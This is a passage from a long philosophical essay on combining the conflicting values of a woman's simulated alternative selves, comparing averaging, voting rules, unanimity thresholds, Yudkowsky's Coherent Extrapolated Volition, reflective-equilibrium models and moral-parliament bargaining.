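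Rankings were used because points from different branches may not be comparable. That is a good reason with the original religious scores but a less convincing one here, because relief work would have the higher total only if a point from the majority were worth nearly ten times as much as a point from the minority. Some of the information lost by using rankings also needs no common scale. The 51 would rather have home and family for certain than a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of relief work and an 11 per cent chance of the order, so by their own standards, relief work and home and family are nearly as good as each other.

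The Borda count does better in this case, giving home and family 149 points, relief work 102 and the order 49. But it treats every step in a ranking as equal. In Mara's original example, the religious group rates the order 70 points above her present life and her present life only 10 points above home and family, yet each step counts as one Borda point.

Ignoring strength of preference can do more damage over a series of choices. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that rules which avoid comparing theories, including the Borda count, can recommend a sequence of choices that every theory rates worse than the opposite choices. In a simple version, 99 branches in three equal groups vote separately on whether Mara should sell her piano, give away her dog and stop going to church. Each proposal would save time and money worth 1 point to two of the groups but take 10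 points from the third, with a different group losing each time. Majority voting approves all three 66–33. If the points add across proposals, every branch self has gained 2 and lost 10, and all 99 would have preferred Mara to change nothing. Rescaling one group's scores would not alter this, because each group is worse off on its own scale.

Grades offer a compromise between rankings and scores. Each branch self could grade an option excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and Mara could choose the option with the highest median grade. According to *Arrow's Theorem*, this method can meet suitably revised versions of Arrow's conditions, because an option's grade need not change when another option is added. But the voters must mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related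 to Arrow's applies. Mara's branch selves learned these words in the same childhood, which may help, but forty years in a convent could change what one of them means by "acceptable".

### Near-identical options

Rankings avoid one problem with averaging. Adding emigration to Mara's list changed which option had the highest rescaled average, but it doesn't change the winner under pairwise majority or the Borda count, because every branch self ranks emigration last.

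Adding a near-copy of a popular option is more likely to cause trouble. Suppose Mara could do relief work with either of two similar agencies, and the service group divides evenly between them. Under plurality, each agency gets 20 votes, and home and family wins with 35. The Borda count can instead wrongly favor the copied option. If three similar agencies are added to a single original one, and every branch self ranks them just below it, the original agency gets 420 points and home and family gets 390. The added agencies raise the original's score because even the branch selves who dislike relief work rank the original above them. Pairwise majority still picks home and family, which beats every agency 60–40.

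The result can also depend on how the branches are grouped. *Moral Uncertainty* makes this objection to following whichever theory one finds most probable. If Mara followed the largest group of branches, she would go abroad. But if she split the service branches into 22 that cared most about medicine and 18 that cared most about clean water, the home group would become the largest and she would go home. Plurality voting on the options avoids this problem because both kinds of service branch still vote for relief work.

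Mara can check for these faults by holding every pairwise vote to look for cycles. She can then repeat the count twice, once with similar options merged and once with them listed separately. If the winner changes, the result probably depends on how the options were listed. But merging options requires judgement, because the branches may disagree about which ones are similar. A service branch self might see no difference between a Carmelite and a Benedictine convent, while a nun who had left one for the other would want them listed separately.

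## Acting only on what the branches agree on

Averaging and voting almost always select an option, even when Mara's branch selves disagree deeply. A more cautious rule would act only where they agree and leave the rest of her life as it is. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) includes this restriction in its proposal for humankind, under which an AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes converged.

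Yudkowsky explains much of the idea through an imaginary hunter-gatherer called Fred, who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could say how to program a safe AI, and different possible futures of Fred would probably write different programs. But he already has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips.

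### Spread, muddle and distance

The essay has three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person. At short distance he would readily agree, at medium distance he would need a long education first, and at long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

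Mara's problem is mainly spread, since two branches drawn at random would belong to the same group only about a third of the time. There is little muddle, because every branch self has a consistent ranking. There would be more if every mother wished she had entered the order and every nun wished she had had children. The distance varies, since Mara could probably grasp the home group's reasons in an afternoon but might need years to appreciate the religious group's.

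Where spread is high, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Arbital's reference page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a milder case. Nearly everyone might want, on reflection, not to be turned into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over toppings.

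Yudkowsky asks for more agreement to act than to refrain. He writes, "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Similarly, if 80 of Mara's branch selves treasured her grandmother's letters and she couldn't see why, she wouldn't have to spend her evenings reading them, but she shouldn't burn them.

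He sets no numerical threshold, and he doesn't simply count how many people hold each preference. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60 per cent. A rule that only counts the branches for and against a change is cruder, but it needs no common scale for strength of feeling.

### Unanimity and lower thresholds

The strictest version is unanimity, which ranks one option above another only if every branch self prefers it. This gives a *partial ranking*, which never contains a cycle but may leave some pairs of options unranked. For Mara it leaves all six pairs unranked, since the widest majority in any pairwise vote was 75–25. No option has unanimous support over her present life, so she stays where she is. Allowing gambles could change this, because all hundred branch selves prefer the earlier gamble between home and family and the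 order to her present life, but bargaining is the method for finding packages of that kind.

A lower threshold permits more changes. If Mara requires 70 per cent support for a change, she can move from her present life to home and family, which seventy-five branch selves favour. If she requires 80 per cent, she can't. She would have trouble defending either number over the other, and chance in the sampling could change the result under either threshold. If exactly 75 per cent of her possible lives favoured the move, a new set of a hundred runs would show less than 70 per cent support about one time in ten and at least 80 per cent about one time in seven.

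When every branch self prefers one of two options, requiring 80 per cent support for a change lets any group larger than 20 per cent block it. The twenty-five religious branch selves could therefore keep Mara from going home, even though they only slightly prefer her present life. They score it at 30 and home and family at 20, a difference of a tenth of the gap between their best and worst options. For the home group, the same move is worth half the gap between their own best and worst options. A high threshold gives weak objections as much power to block a change as strong ones, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid by considering the strength of preferences.

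A high enough threshold prevents cycles. With four options, no cycle can occur if each preference in the combined ranking needs the support of more than three quarters of the branch selves. A cycle among four options has at most four links, such as A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. Fewer than a quarter of the branch selves disagree with each link, so those who disagree with at least one link make up less than the whole group. At least one branch self must therefore agree with every link, but her own ranking would then contain a cycle, which is impossible.

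With four options, the threshold must be above three quarters to rule out cycles. Suppose four groups of twenty-five rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with exactly 75 per cent support. In general, with *m* options, a threshold above (*m* − 1)/*m* rules out cycles, so more options require a higher threshold. With ten options, Mara would need more than 90 per cent agreement to be certain of avoiding a cycle.

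A threshold can still let Mara reach a life in stages that it would not let her choose directly. Suppose that 60 branch selves rank relief work first, home second and the order third, 20 rank them home, order, relief work, and 20 rank them order, relief work, home. If she started in the order, an 80 per cent rule would let her leave for home and then leave home for relief work, but it would not let her go straight from the order to relief work, which only 60 branch selves prefer. She can avoid this by comparing every option with the life she started in. Unanimity doesn't have the problem, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, everyone also prefers A to C.

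### More runs make unanimity harder

Most methods become more reliable as the operators add runs, but a unanimity rule becomes less likely to authorise anything. Suppose nearly all of Mara's possible lives favour some change, and each branch has an independent 1 per cent chance of dissenting. Ten branches are unanimous 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), a hundred are unanimous 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand are unanimous about once in 23,000 attempts. The rule's answer therefore depends on how many branches the operators run, even though Mara's possible lives are the same in each case.

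A 95 per cent threshold doesn't have this fault. With the same 1 per cent rate of dissent, a hundred branches would pass it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and a thousand would pass it almost without fail.

Unanimity also makes the choice of filters far more important. If even one addicted branch self wants heroin, the advice that Mara should never take it loses unanimous support. The operators could restore unanimity by excluding that branch, but the same power would let them manufacture agreement on other questions by finding a reason to exclude each dissenter.

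On the evidence reading, it is hard to see why one contrary measurement should override ninety-nine others. A veto makes more sense on the claims reading, if each branch self has a claim that the others can't outvote. Even then, the strength of a branch self's veto should not depend on whether the operators happened to run the life that produced her.

### What agreement can still deliver

Agreement is more useful for ruling aims out. Philosophers who discuss idealised selves sometimes imagine one with an outlandish aim, such as eating as many bricks as possible or filling the universe with as much helium as possible. None of Mara's hundred branch selves is likely to want either, so she can reject both aims without first deciding whether service matters more than prayer.

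A more realistic example is the earlier option of emigrating and cutting off all contact with her family. All hundred branch selves rank it below both her present life and home and family, so unanimity excludes it.

Mara could treat strong objections as vetoes even without unanimity. Sixty branch selves rank relief work last of the original four options, and forty rank the order last. If she strikes out any option that at least a fifth of them rank last, only home and family and her present life remain. Last-place rankings are a fairly crude measure of objections, because once emigration is on the list, the home group ranks it last instead of relief work. Asking each branch self whether she would deeply regret an option would work better.

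Branch selves who disagree about particulars may also share general aims. The relief worker, the mother and the nun could all want Mara to look after her health, stay in touch with her sister and get out of debt. Each of these would help in any of the four lives. A shared aim can also be demanding. If all hundred regret spending too little time with their father during his last illness, Mara has a strong reason to visit him now, whatever she decides about the convent.

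People who disagree about an answer can sometimes agree on a method for finding it. Arbital describes two scientists who believe in very different values for the mass of an electron. Neither would accept a figure halfway between the two values, but both might accept the result of an experiment. Mara's branch selves might similarly agree that she should stay with a relief team and in a convent before choosing. Agreement is harder once they know their own conclusions, since a nun who expects a week in a field hospital to win Mara over to relief work may oppose the visit for that reason.

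### The authority of the default

Whenever the branches disagree, Mara keeps her present life, which is strange because no branch self ranks it first. To see how much the outcome depends on the starting point, suppose the same hundred branch selves advised women who started in different lives.

| Life she starts in | More than half must agree | At least 70% must agree | At least 80% must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
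| A: relief work | Moves to B | Stays in A | Stays in A |
| B: home and family | Stays in B | Stays in B | Stays in B |
| C: contemplative order | Moves to B | Moves to B | Stays in C |
| D: present life | Moves to B | Moves to B | Stays in D |

Under simple majority rule, all four women end up at home with a family. With an 80 per cent threshold, all four stay in the lives they started with, and one of them remains in relief work even though sixty of the hundred branch selves rank it last. A high threshold therefore favours the life a woman already has, whether or not it has the broadest support.

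There are reasons to protect it. Mara knows her present life from the inside, and the simulation's account of the others could be wrong. Leaving has drawbacks that the scores may not include, and some changes are hard to reverse. Yudkowsky also points out that people are bad at judging what others would want on reflection and strongly tend to interfere in their lives "for their own good". He thinks that between ordinary friends, the matter is settled if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees. A rule that makes interference difficult gives some protection against this tendency.

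But these reasons favour keeping options open, and carrying on as before can sometimes close them. If Mara spends another fifteen years in her present life, she may lose the chance to have children, just as she would by entering the order. A year in relief work, however, might leave all four lives open. Mara could therefore require very wide agreement before an irreversible step and much less before one she can undo, and she should count a long delay as a step too.

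Arbital gives another reason not to treat inaction as the natural response to disagreement. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A friend could offer her all three at once and see which she picks, find out which she enjoys most, or explain that her preferences are circular and ask what she wants done about it. He could also let her choose for herself and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Any of these would help her more than refusing to deal with her because her preferences are inconsistent. Similarly, if two people want juice and no kind suits both, the page recommends finding a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and tossing a coin to decide who gets the better deal.

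In a passage added before he published the essay, Yudkowsky worried that his rules about agreement might themselves create inertia, making it too hard to move far from the programmers' first design. Compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore made the rules optional, to be included in the initial design only if they don't cause this kind of paralysis. Mara would face the same problem if she applied her threshold to itself. If she starts with 80 per cent and seventy-five branch selves think 70 per cent would be better, they can't change the rule because they are five short of the eighty it requires.

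### When agreement proves little

Unanimity among a hundred branches is weaker evidence than it looks, because other lives that the simulator could have produced might dissent. If 3 per cent of all possible simulated lives dissented, a random hundred would still contain no dissenter about 5 per cent of the time. And if a fault in the simulator affects every branch, the selves will all make the same mistake, which could also happen with a majority vote.

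The starting state can have a similar effect. Suppose a teacher told Mara at eleven that she had no head for science, and all hundred branch selves advise her against training as a doctor. They could agree without coordinating because they all remember the remark. The operators could check whether it caused the agreement by running some branches from a version of Mara who never heard it. If half of those branch selves favoured medicine, the original agreement would be better evidence of the remark's influence than of whether medicine suits her. On the claims reading, she might reply that the remark is part of who she is. But if the remark was false, the advice rests on a mistake about her abilities, which she can correct on either reading.

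As Sobel warned, vague wording makes agreement easy to get. All hundred branch selves would probably endorse "a life of service", since the nun thinks prayer serves the world and the mother thinks raising children does. The service group still gives the order a score of 0. Mara can test a shared aim by asking whether it rules out anything she might otherwise do. "See your parents every year" passes this test, because some enclosed orders would not allow it. "Be true to yourself" fails, because it rules out nothing that any branch self wants.

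Someone could also keep rephrasing a question until every branch self said yes. If each new wording had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting a unanimous yes by accident, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent after three wordings and 81 per cent after sixteen. Yudkowsky sees a similar danger in trying one definition of what people want after another. He would let programmers search for a definition that produces agreement, but suggests a limit of about three tries and wants someone to check that the answer makes sense. He would have them rethink the whole strategy as soon as the first try failed, and would be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen.

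### Do different paths reach the same end point?

The case for waiting until the branches agree would be stronger if more reflection reliably brought them together. Nobody can test this with whole lives, but philosophers have simulated a simpler process called *reflective equilibrium*, in which someone adjusts her judgements about particular cases and her general principles until they fit each other.

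Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses a computer model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun. An agent in the model starts with some commitments, adopts a theory, and then revises each in turn to raise its total score:

score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the agent's current commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when many conclusions follow from the theory's few principles, and *faithfulness* is higher when the current commitments stay close to the original ones.

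In one example, the agent starts with three judgements. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. One possible principle is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It fits the judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. Given the weights in this example, the agent adopts the principle and gives up the conflicting judgement. A different agent might have kept that judgement and looked for another principle.

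Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of background arguments, each about seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting points, for a total of 26,000 simulation set-ups. The agents did not always reach a unique end point, but the process increased agreement. He ran another 65,580 set-ups from 30 sets of arguments, using every possible consistent starting point. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several different outcomes, but not every outcome. For Mara, this would mean that more reflection could narrow the range of her branch selves' values but still leave more than one set of values.

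Real lives probably diverge more than these agents do. In the model, two runs from the same starting point can diverge only when several adjustments score equally well and the program picks one at random. Nothing in the model corresponds to the nurse whose values depended on which placement came first. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes a model closer to her situation, in which agents encounter cases one at a time. When a case conflicts with a principle, an agent can ignore its intuition, put the case aside, change the principle or become more tolerant of exceptions. Two agents who start out the same may respond differently to a conflict and end up with different principles.

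Baumgaertner and Lassiter find that it is surprisingly hard for a community of such agents to settle on a small number of end points. Giving the agents the same intuitions, the same initial principles and similar ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence, but even with extensive support of this kind, they could still reach different end points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because their members talk to one another. Mara's branch selves share a childhood and a starting point, but they have never talked to one another.

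How often two lives end alike depends on how many of their turning points have lasting effects. Suppose a life has three forks, each with two equally likely branches. If the effects never fade, two runs will end alike only if they take the same path, which happens one time in eight. If each fork has an independent 50 per cent chance of making no lasting difference, they will end alike about 42 per cent of the time (0.75³). Neither model can establish how often effects fade in a human life, and such results may depend on the settings. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), which tests four versions of the model that Freivogel used, advises choosing among them according to the context.

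Running the branches for longer might make agreement rarer. *CEV*, a forum post, concludes that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates. A commenter replies that it would be better to find what people agree on first and extrapolate afterwards. Similarly, Yudkowsky would accept a rule that extrapolates only far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, provided that these don't conflict with vetoes from their more distant selves. Mara could ask each branch self for her ranking after five, ten, twenty and forty years. If ninety-five agreed at ten years and only seventy-five at forty, she would have to decide whether the later disagreement came from wisdom or from drift.

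The argument for continuing to wait for agreement works only if Mara has no firm values of her own to lose. Under this argument, she gains by waiting if her branches would eventually converge, and if they never would, all the end points are equally good, so she loses nothing by following one of them. But suppose she is certain that she should look after her disabled brother, and some of the longer runs end with women who no longer care about him. If the branches never converge, those women's indifference has no special authority, and by following one of them Mara would stop looking after her brother because of an accident of the simulation.

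## A parliament in which the branch selves vote and bargain

Under an 80 per cent threshold, the twenty-five religious branch selves can keep Mara from going home even though they object only mildly. They might drop the objection in return for something they want more. A parliament lets the branch selves offer one another such trades before they decide.

### From moral theories to branch selves

The idea comes from work on uncertainty between moral theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace it to a suggestion that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2006 and sketched informally in 2009. An uncertain person imagines an assembly in which each theory holds seats in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. If she is 90 per cent confident in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism, the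 assembly might let her live for herself in most respects but have her give away part of her income, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on everything else to win that point.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 gave the seats in their parliament to versions of one person instead of to theories. These versions are extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote and trade with one another. Mara's hundred branches all start from her at thirty, so only the paths differ, and each branch self has one seat. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accepted that such a parliament might fail as a definition of what is good for a person, but they thought they would know more about their own values if they learned what their own parliaments had decided.

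### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour a voting rule called *proportional chances voting*. Before voting, the delegates negotiate. They can swap a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option on each motion, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

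Majority rule lets 51 delegates ignore the other 49, but the lottery gives even a small group some bargaining power. If 49 of the 100 delegates vote for an outcome that the majority may hate, it has a 49 per cent chance of being chosen, so the majority has a reason to offer concessions.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count the welfare of vertebrates and want linguine with clams, ten count all animals and want lentil curry, and twenty hold only that eating pork is always wrong. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but none strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, but they concede that the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict.

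*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives a similar case with numbers. Giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and canaries in another, and a rescuer can fully block only one shaft. She is equally confident in two theories, one that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the giraffes scores 10 on both theories. Saving the canaries scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second. If she blocks neither shaft, some of each survive, which scores 16 and 8. Without a deal, an even lottery between the two rescues would be worth 15 to the first theory's delegate and 7.5 to the second's. Both delegates do better by agreeing to block neither shaft, although neither delegate ranks that option first.

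A real lottery could still select an option that hardly anyone supports. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, they need not discover the trick the way members of a real parliament would.

Mara's branch selves have less to trade than the delegates in these examples. Their scores on the 0-to-1 scale used for averaging are as follows.

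| Group | Seats | A: relief work | B: home and family | C: order | D: present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 40 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Home | 35 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Religion | 25 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

If each group votes for its favourite, the lottery gives relief work a 40 per cent chance, home and family 35 per cent and the order 25 per cent. This is worth 0.61 to the service group, 0.425 to the home group and 0.32 to the religious group. No deal over these four options would help one group without hurting another. If we multiply the home group's scores by 0.213 and the religious group's by 0.936, leave the service group's unchanged, and add the scores for each option, then relief work, the order, and home and family each total 1, and her present life totals 0.79. Any lottery over the first three therefore totals 1, and no lottery can total more. But a deal that helped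 one group and hurt none would have to raise the total. No two groups can do better for themselves by pooling their votes, either.

If the delegates make no deal, relief work has the most votes, so Newberry and Ord's final step would send Mara abroad, to the life that sixty of her branch selves rank last. If the home and religious delegates had known that the largest bloc would win, they could have united behind home and family and won 60–40. Their false belief, which was meant to encourage compromise, would have kept them from forming the only alliance that could help them.

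### Nash bargaining and the disagreement point

A parliament could also reach its decision by bargaining alone, without a vote. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions for a reasonable bargain, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list:

- Rescaling one bargainer's scores does not change the result.
- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest.
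- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the option with the largest product of the bargainers' gains over the *disagreement point*, the outcome they get if they fail to agree. For example, if one deal gives two people gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the rule picks the first, because 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12.

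Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version, in which the weights become exponents. For Mara's three groups, the score of an option or lottery *x* is

N(*x*) = (*u*ₛ(*x*) − *d*ₛ)^0.40 × (*u*ₕ(*x*) − *d*ₕ)^0.35 × (*u*ᵣ(*x*) − *d*ᵣ)^0.25,

where *u* is a group's score for *x*, *d* is its score for the disagreement point, and the letters s, h and r stand for service, home and religion. Only outcomes that leave every group at or above its disagreement score are eligible.

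This formula avoids two problems with other rules. Splitting the service group into subgroups of 22 and 18 with identical scores changes nothing, because *g*^0.22 × *g*^0.18 = *g*^0.40. The units don't matter either. If the religious group's scores were a hundred times larger, every product would grow by the same factor of about 3.2, and the same outcome would come first. Mara could therefore use the scores without normalising them.

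Suppose that Mara carries on with her present life if the branch selves fail to agree. The disagreement scores are then 0.4 for the service group, 0.5 for the home group and 0.3 for the religious group. The best bargain is a lottery with about a 1 per cent chance of relief work, a 79 per cent chance of home and family and a 20 per cent chance of the order. The service group gains 0.085, the home group 0.35 and the religious group 0.057. The religious group would refuse a guarantee of home and family, because it scores that life at only 0.2, below its disagreement score of 0.3, so the others have to offer it a chance of the order.

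This result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what that outcome would be. They consider using each side's worst available option, a lottery over the sides' favourites, or something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

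| What each group gets if the talks fail | A: relief work | B: home and family | C: order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's present life | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Its own lowest-scoring option | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| The same, with emigration added to the list | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| A lottery over the groups' favourites | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Relief work | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The third row brings back the earlier option of emigrating, which no branch self wants and which the home group scores at −3 on this scale. If the home group gets −3 when the talks fail, almost any bargain is a huge gain for it, and improving its position further hardly raises the product. The rule therefore gives nearly everything to the other groups. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse for someone and better for nobody than an available alternative. This would remove emigration and restore the second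 row.

Kaczmarek and colleagues give each delegate a share of the person's money in proportion to its weight, which the delegate can spend however it likes if there is no deal. In one of their examples, Jane thinks it equally likely that creating happy people is very good or very bad. Without a deal, half her savings would go to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme. The two would cancel out, which is worth 0 to both delegates. Each delegate would value spending all the money on bed nets against malaria at 3, so they agree to buy nets. When a choice can't be divided, each delegate owns a lottery ticket instead. Mara's disagreement point would then be the lottery over the groups' favourites, which leaves the groups nothing to trade.

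Mara's present life is probably the best disagreement point, because she will continue living it if the branch selves give her no usable advice. But this choice, like requiring wide agreement, favours whatever life a person already has. In the last row, a woman who already does relief work stays in it because the service delegates could not gain from any change.

### Trading across issues

The branch selves can offer one another more if they decide several things at once. Suppose that in any life outside the order, Mara could also spend a few weeks each year on a religious retreat. The retreat would add 0.3 to the religious group's score and subtract 0.05 from the score of each other group, because those groups would rather she spent the time and money differently.

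If the branch selves vote on the two questions separately, home and family beats Mara's present life 75–25 and the retreat loses 75–25, with the religious group on the losing side both times. If every group must consent to each change, the religious group blocks the move home and the other two block the retreat, so nothing changes. But all three groups prefer making both changes to keeping her present life.

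| Outcome | Service | Home | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present life | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Home and family | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Home and family, with the retreat | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gain from the package over present life | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With the retreat available, the Nash bargain starting from Mara's present life gives home and family with the retreat a 99 per cent chance and relief work with the retreat the remaining 1 per cent. The religious group no longer needs a chance that Mara joins the order as compensation.

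The retreat also makes a deal possible for delegates who would otherwise face the lottery over their favourites. They could agree to an 80 per cent chance of home and family and a 20 per cent chance of relief work, with the retreat included in both cases. This would be worth 0.63, 0.75 and 0.46 to the three groups, which is more than each gets from the original lottery.

Trading helps the religious group only if it has something the others want. Under simple majority rule, the other seventy-five delegates could vote through home and family without the retreat, so they would have no reason to offer it. The group gets the retreat because the others need its consent or want it to give up its chance of winning the lottery.

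Bundling decisions also prevents some bad sequences of choices. In the earlier example of the piano, the dog and the church, delegates who considered all three sacrifices together would agree to reject them.

But the result then depends on which decisions Mara bundles. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the "problem of small worlds". In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory that gives most weight to the donation and a common-sense theory that gives most weight to the killing. If she bargains over each question separately, she should toss a coin for each under the rule, which is worth 0 on average according to both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and funds work to reduce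 extinction risk, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 according to each theory.

Averaging gives the same answer in either case, provided the scores add across the two questions. For bargaining, the only non-arbitrary scope seems to be every decision in a person's life, which nobody could work through. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider together all the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily choose among four combinations. Mara could likewise decide about her work, the retreat, her savings and visits to her parents, but not about everything she will do at sixty. This limit seems sensible, but it is vague, and the result can still depend on whether someone thinks to mention the retreat.

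### Bargaining compared with averaging

Maximizing the Nash product also maximizes the weighted average of the logarithms of the groups' gains. Logarithms rise more slowly as gains grow, so a small gain counts for more when it goes to a group that has gained little than to one that has already gained a lot. Plain averaging does not account for how much each group has already gained. It gives Mara home and family, with an average score of 0.64, but leaves the religious group worse off than in her present life. The original bargain, without the retreat, averages only 0.58 but leaves no group worse off in expectation.

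This preference for compromise looks attractive in another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples. James is dividing a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare, and he is unsure how much animal suffering matters. Many people in his position want to split the money. Under averaging, unless the benefits of further spending diminish, either it is best to give everything to one cause or every division is equally good. Bargaining can lead to a split, and if the disagreement point is each theory's worst option, the shares match his confidence in the two theories.

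But the bargaining rule rates splitting the budget evenly and tossing a coin for all of it equally, because each theory's expected share is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. The rule protects each theory's expected score but not its actual score. So a lottery can count as a compromise for Mara even though she will live only one of the lives in it.

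In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging, in which each theory's scores have the same spread. Their main reasons are the small-worlds problem and the treatment of lotteries. They think the most plausible defence of bargaining is that it gives extreme theories less power, although these theories keep some. They are more favourable to bargaining in the published version, where, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, they find it neither obviously better nor clearly worse than averaging.

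The small-worlds problem is less serious for Mara than for Jenny, because Mara has one very large decision and can attach a few related questions to it. The objection about lotteries is more serious for Mara, because a lottery would decide her whole life. Bargaining still has the advantage of needing no common scale.

### What the delegates know, and whom they serve

As Sobel's objections imply, no delegate can compare her own life with the others from experience. To bargain, she only has to know which packages she prefers, but her ignorance can still affect the result. Suppose the service group scores the order at 0 out of 10 because it has never been inside a convent, but would score it at 3 if it knew convent life better. With a score of 3, the original bargain would give the order a 27 per cent chance instead of 20 per cent.

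The delegates could tell one another about their lives, which they couldn't do if each reported separately. A nun could correct a relief worker who thinks nuns never speak, but she might not be able to convey what prayer has come to mean to her. As before, the remaining errors are easier to tolerate if the parliament's decision is treated as evidence of what is good for Mara than if it defines what is good for her.

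Someone must also choose the delegates, and a parliament cannot correct a biased selection. Bargaining from Mara's present life limits the damage, though. When the operators added fifty religious runs, the order overtook home and family in the average of the rescaled scores. The same runs would raise the order's chance from 25 to 50 per cent in proportional chances voting, but only from 20 to 28 per cent in the Nash bargain, because the other groups must still do at least as well as in her present life.

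Even a fair selection of delegates might not act in Mara's interest. Unlike a delegate for a moral theory, a branch self is a person with interests of her own. She might recommend the convent because she wants there to be more people like her, or prolong the debate because the simulation will end when it does. She might even see the thirty-year-old Mara as a stranger and vote for whatever would be most entertaining to watch. Mara can reduce this risk by asking each branch self only to score the options for Mara's sake, then applying the bargaining formula to those scores. The delegates then can't prolong a debate because they never meet, but they also can't explain their lives to one another or invent new packages.

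### Threats and false reports

A delegate who could make failure to agree worse for the others would gain power over them. Suppose ninety-nine branch selves prefer one option and a single branch self prefers another. Each side scores its own choice at 1 and the other side's at 0. If failure to agree would score 0 for the single branch self but −100 for the ninety-nine, the weighted Nash rule picks her option with certainty, because the others have so much more to lose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition under which a very small minority wins in this way.

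The best protection against threats is to fix the disagreement point, the outcome if the talks fail, before they begin. If that outcome is Mara's present life, a delegate can threaten to reject every offer but cannot make that life worse. Threats would be more dangerous if each group could choose what happened after a breakdown.

Delegates can also gain by lying about their scores, but too large a lie can prevent a deal. Suppose that in the original bargain the religious group pretends to like Mara's present life more than it does, so that it seems to need a deal less. Reporting a score of 40 instead of 30 raises the order's chance from 20 to 31 per cent, and reporting 50 raises it to 42 per cent. If the group reports 60, no bargain can satisfy every group, and Mara keeps her present life.

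Under proportional chances voting without deals, a delegate has no reason to vote for anything but her favourite, because her vote matters only if the lottery draws it. Once delegates can make deals, they may bluff about what they would accept. Newberry and Ord point out that most voting systems reward some misrepresentation and suggest avoiding the problem by stipulating what the delegates don't know. In Mara's case, the operators could estimate each branch self's scores from the choices she made in her simulated life, before she had any reason to mislead them. But a choice made at fifty may not clearly show what she thinks a thirty-year-old should do.

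### Drawing lots for a life

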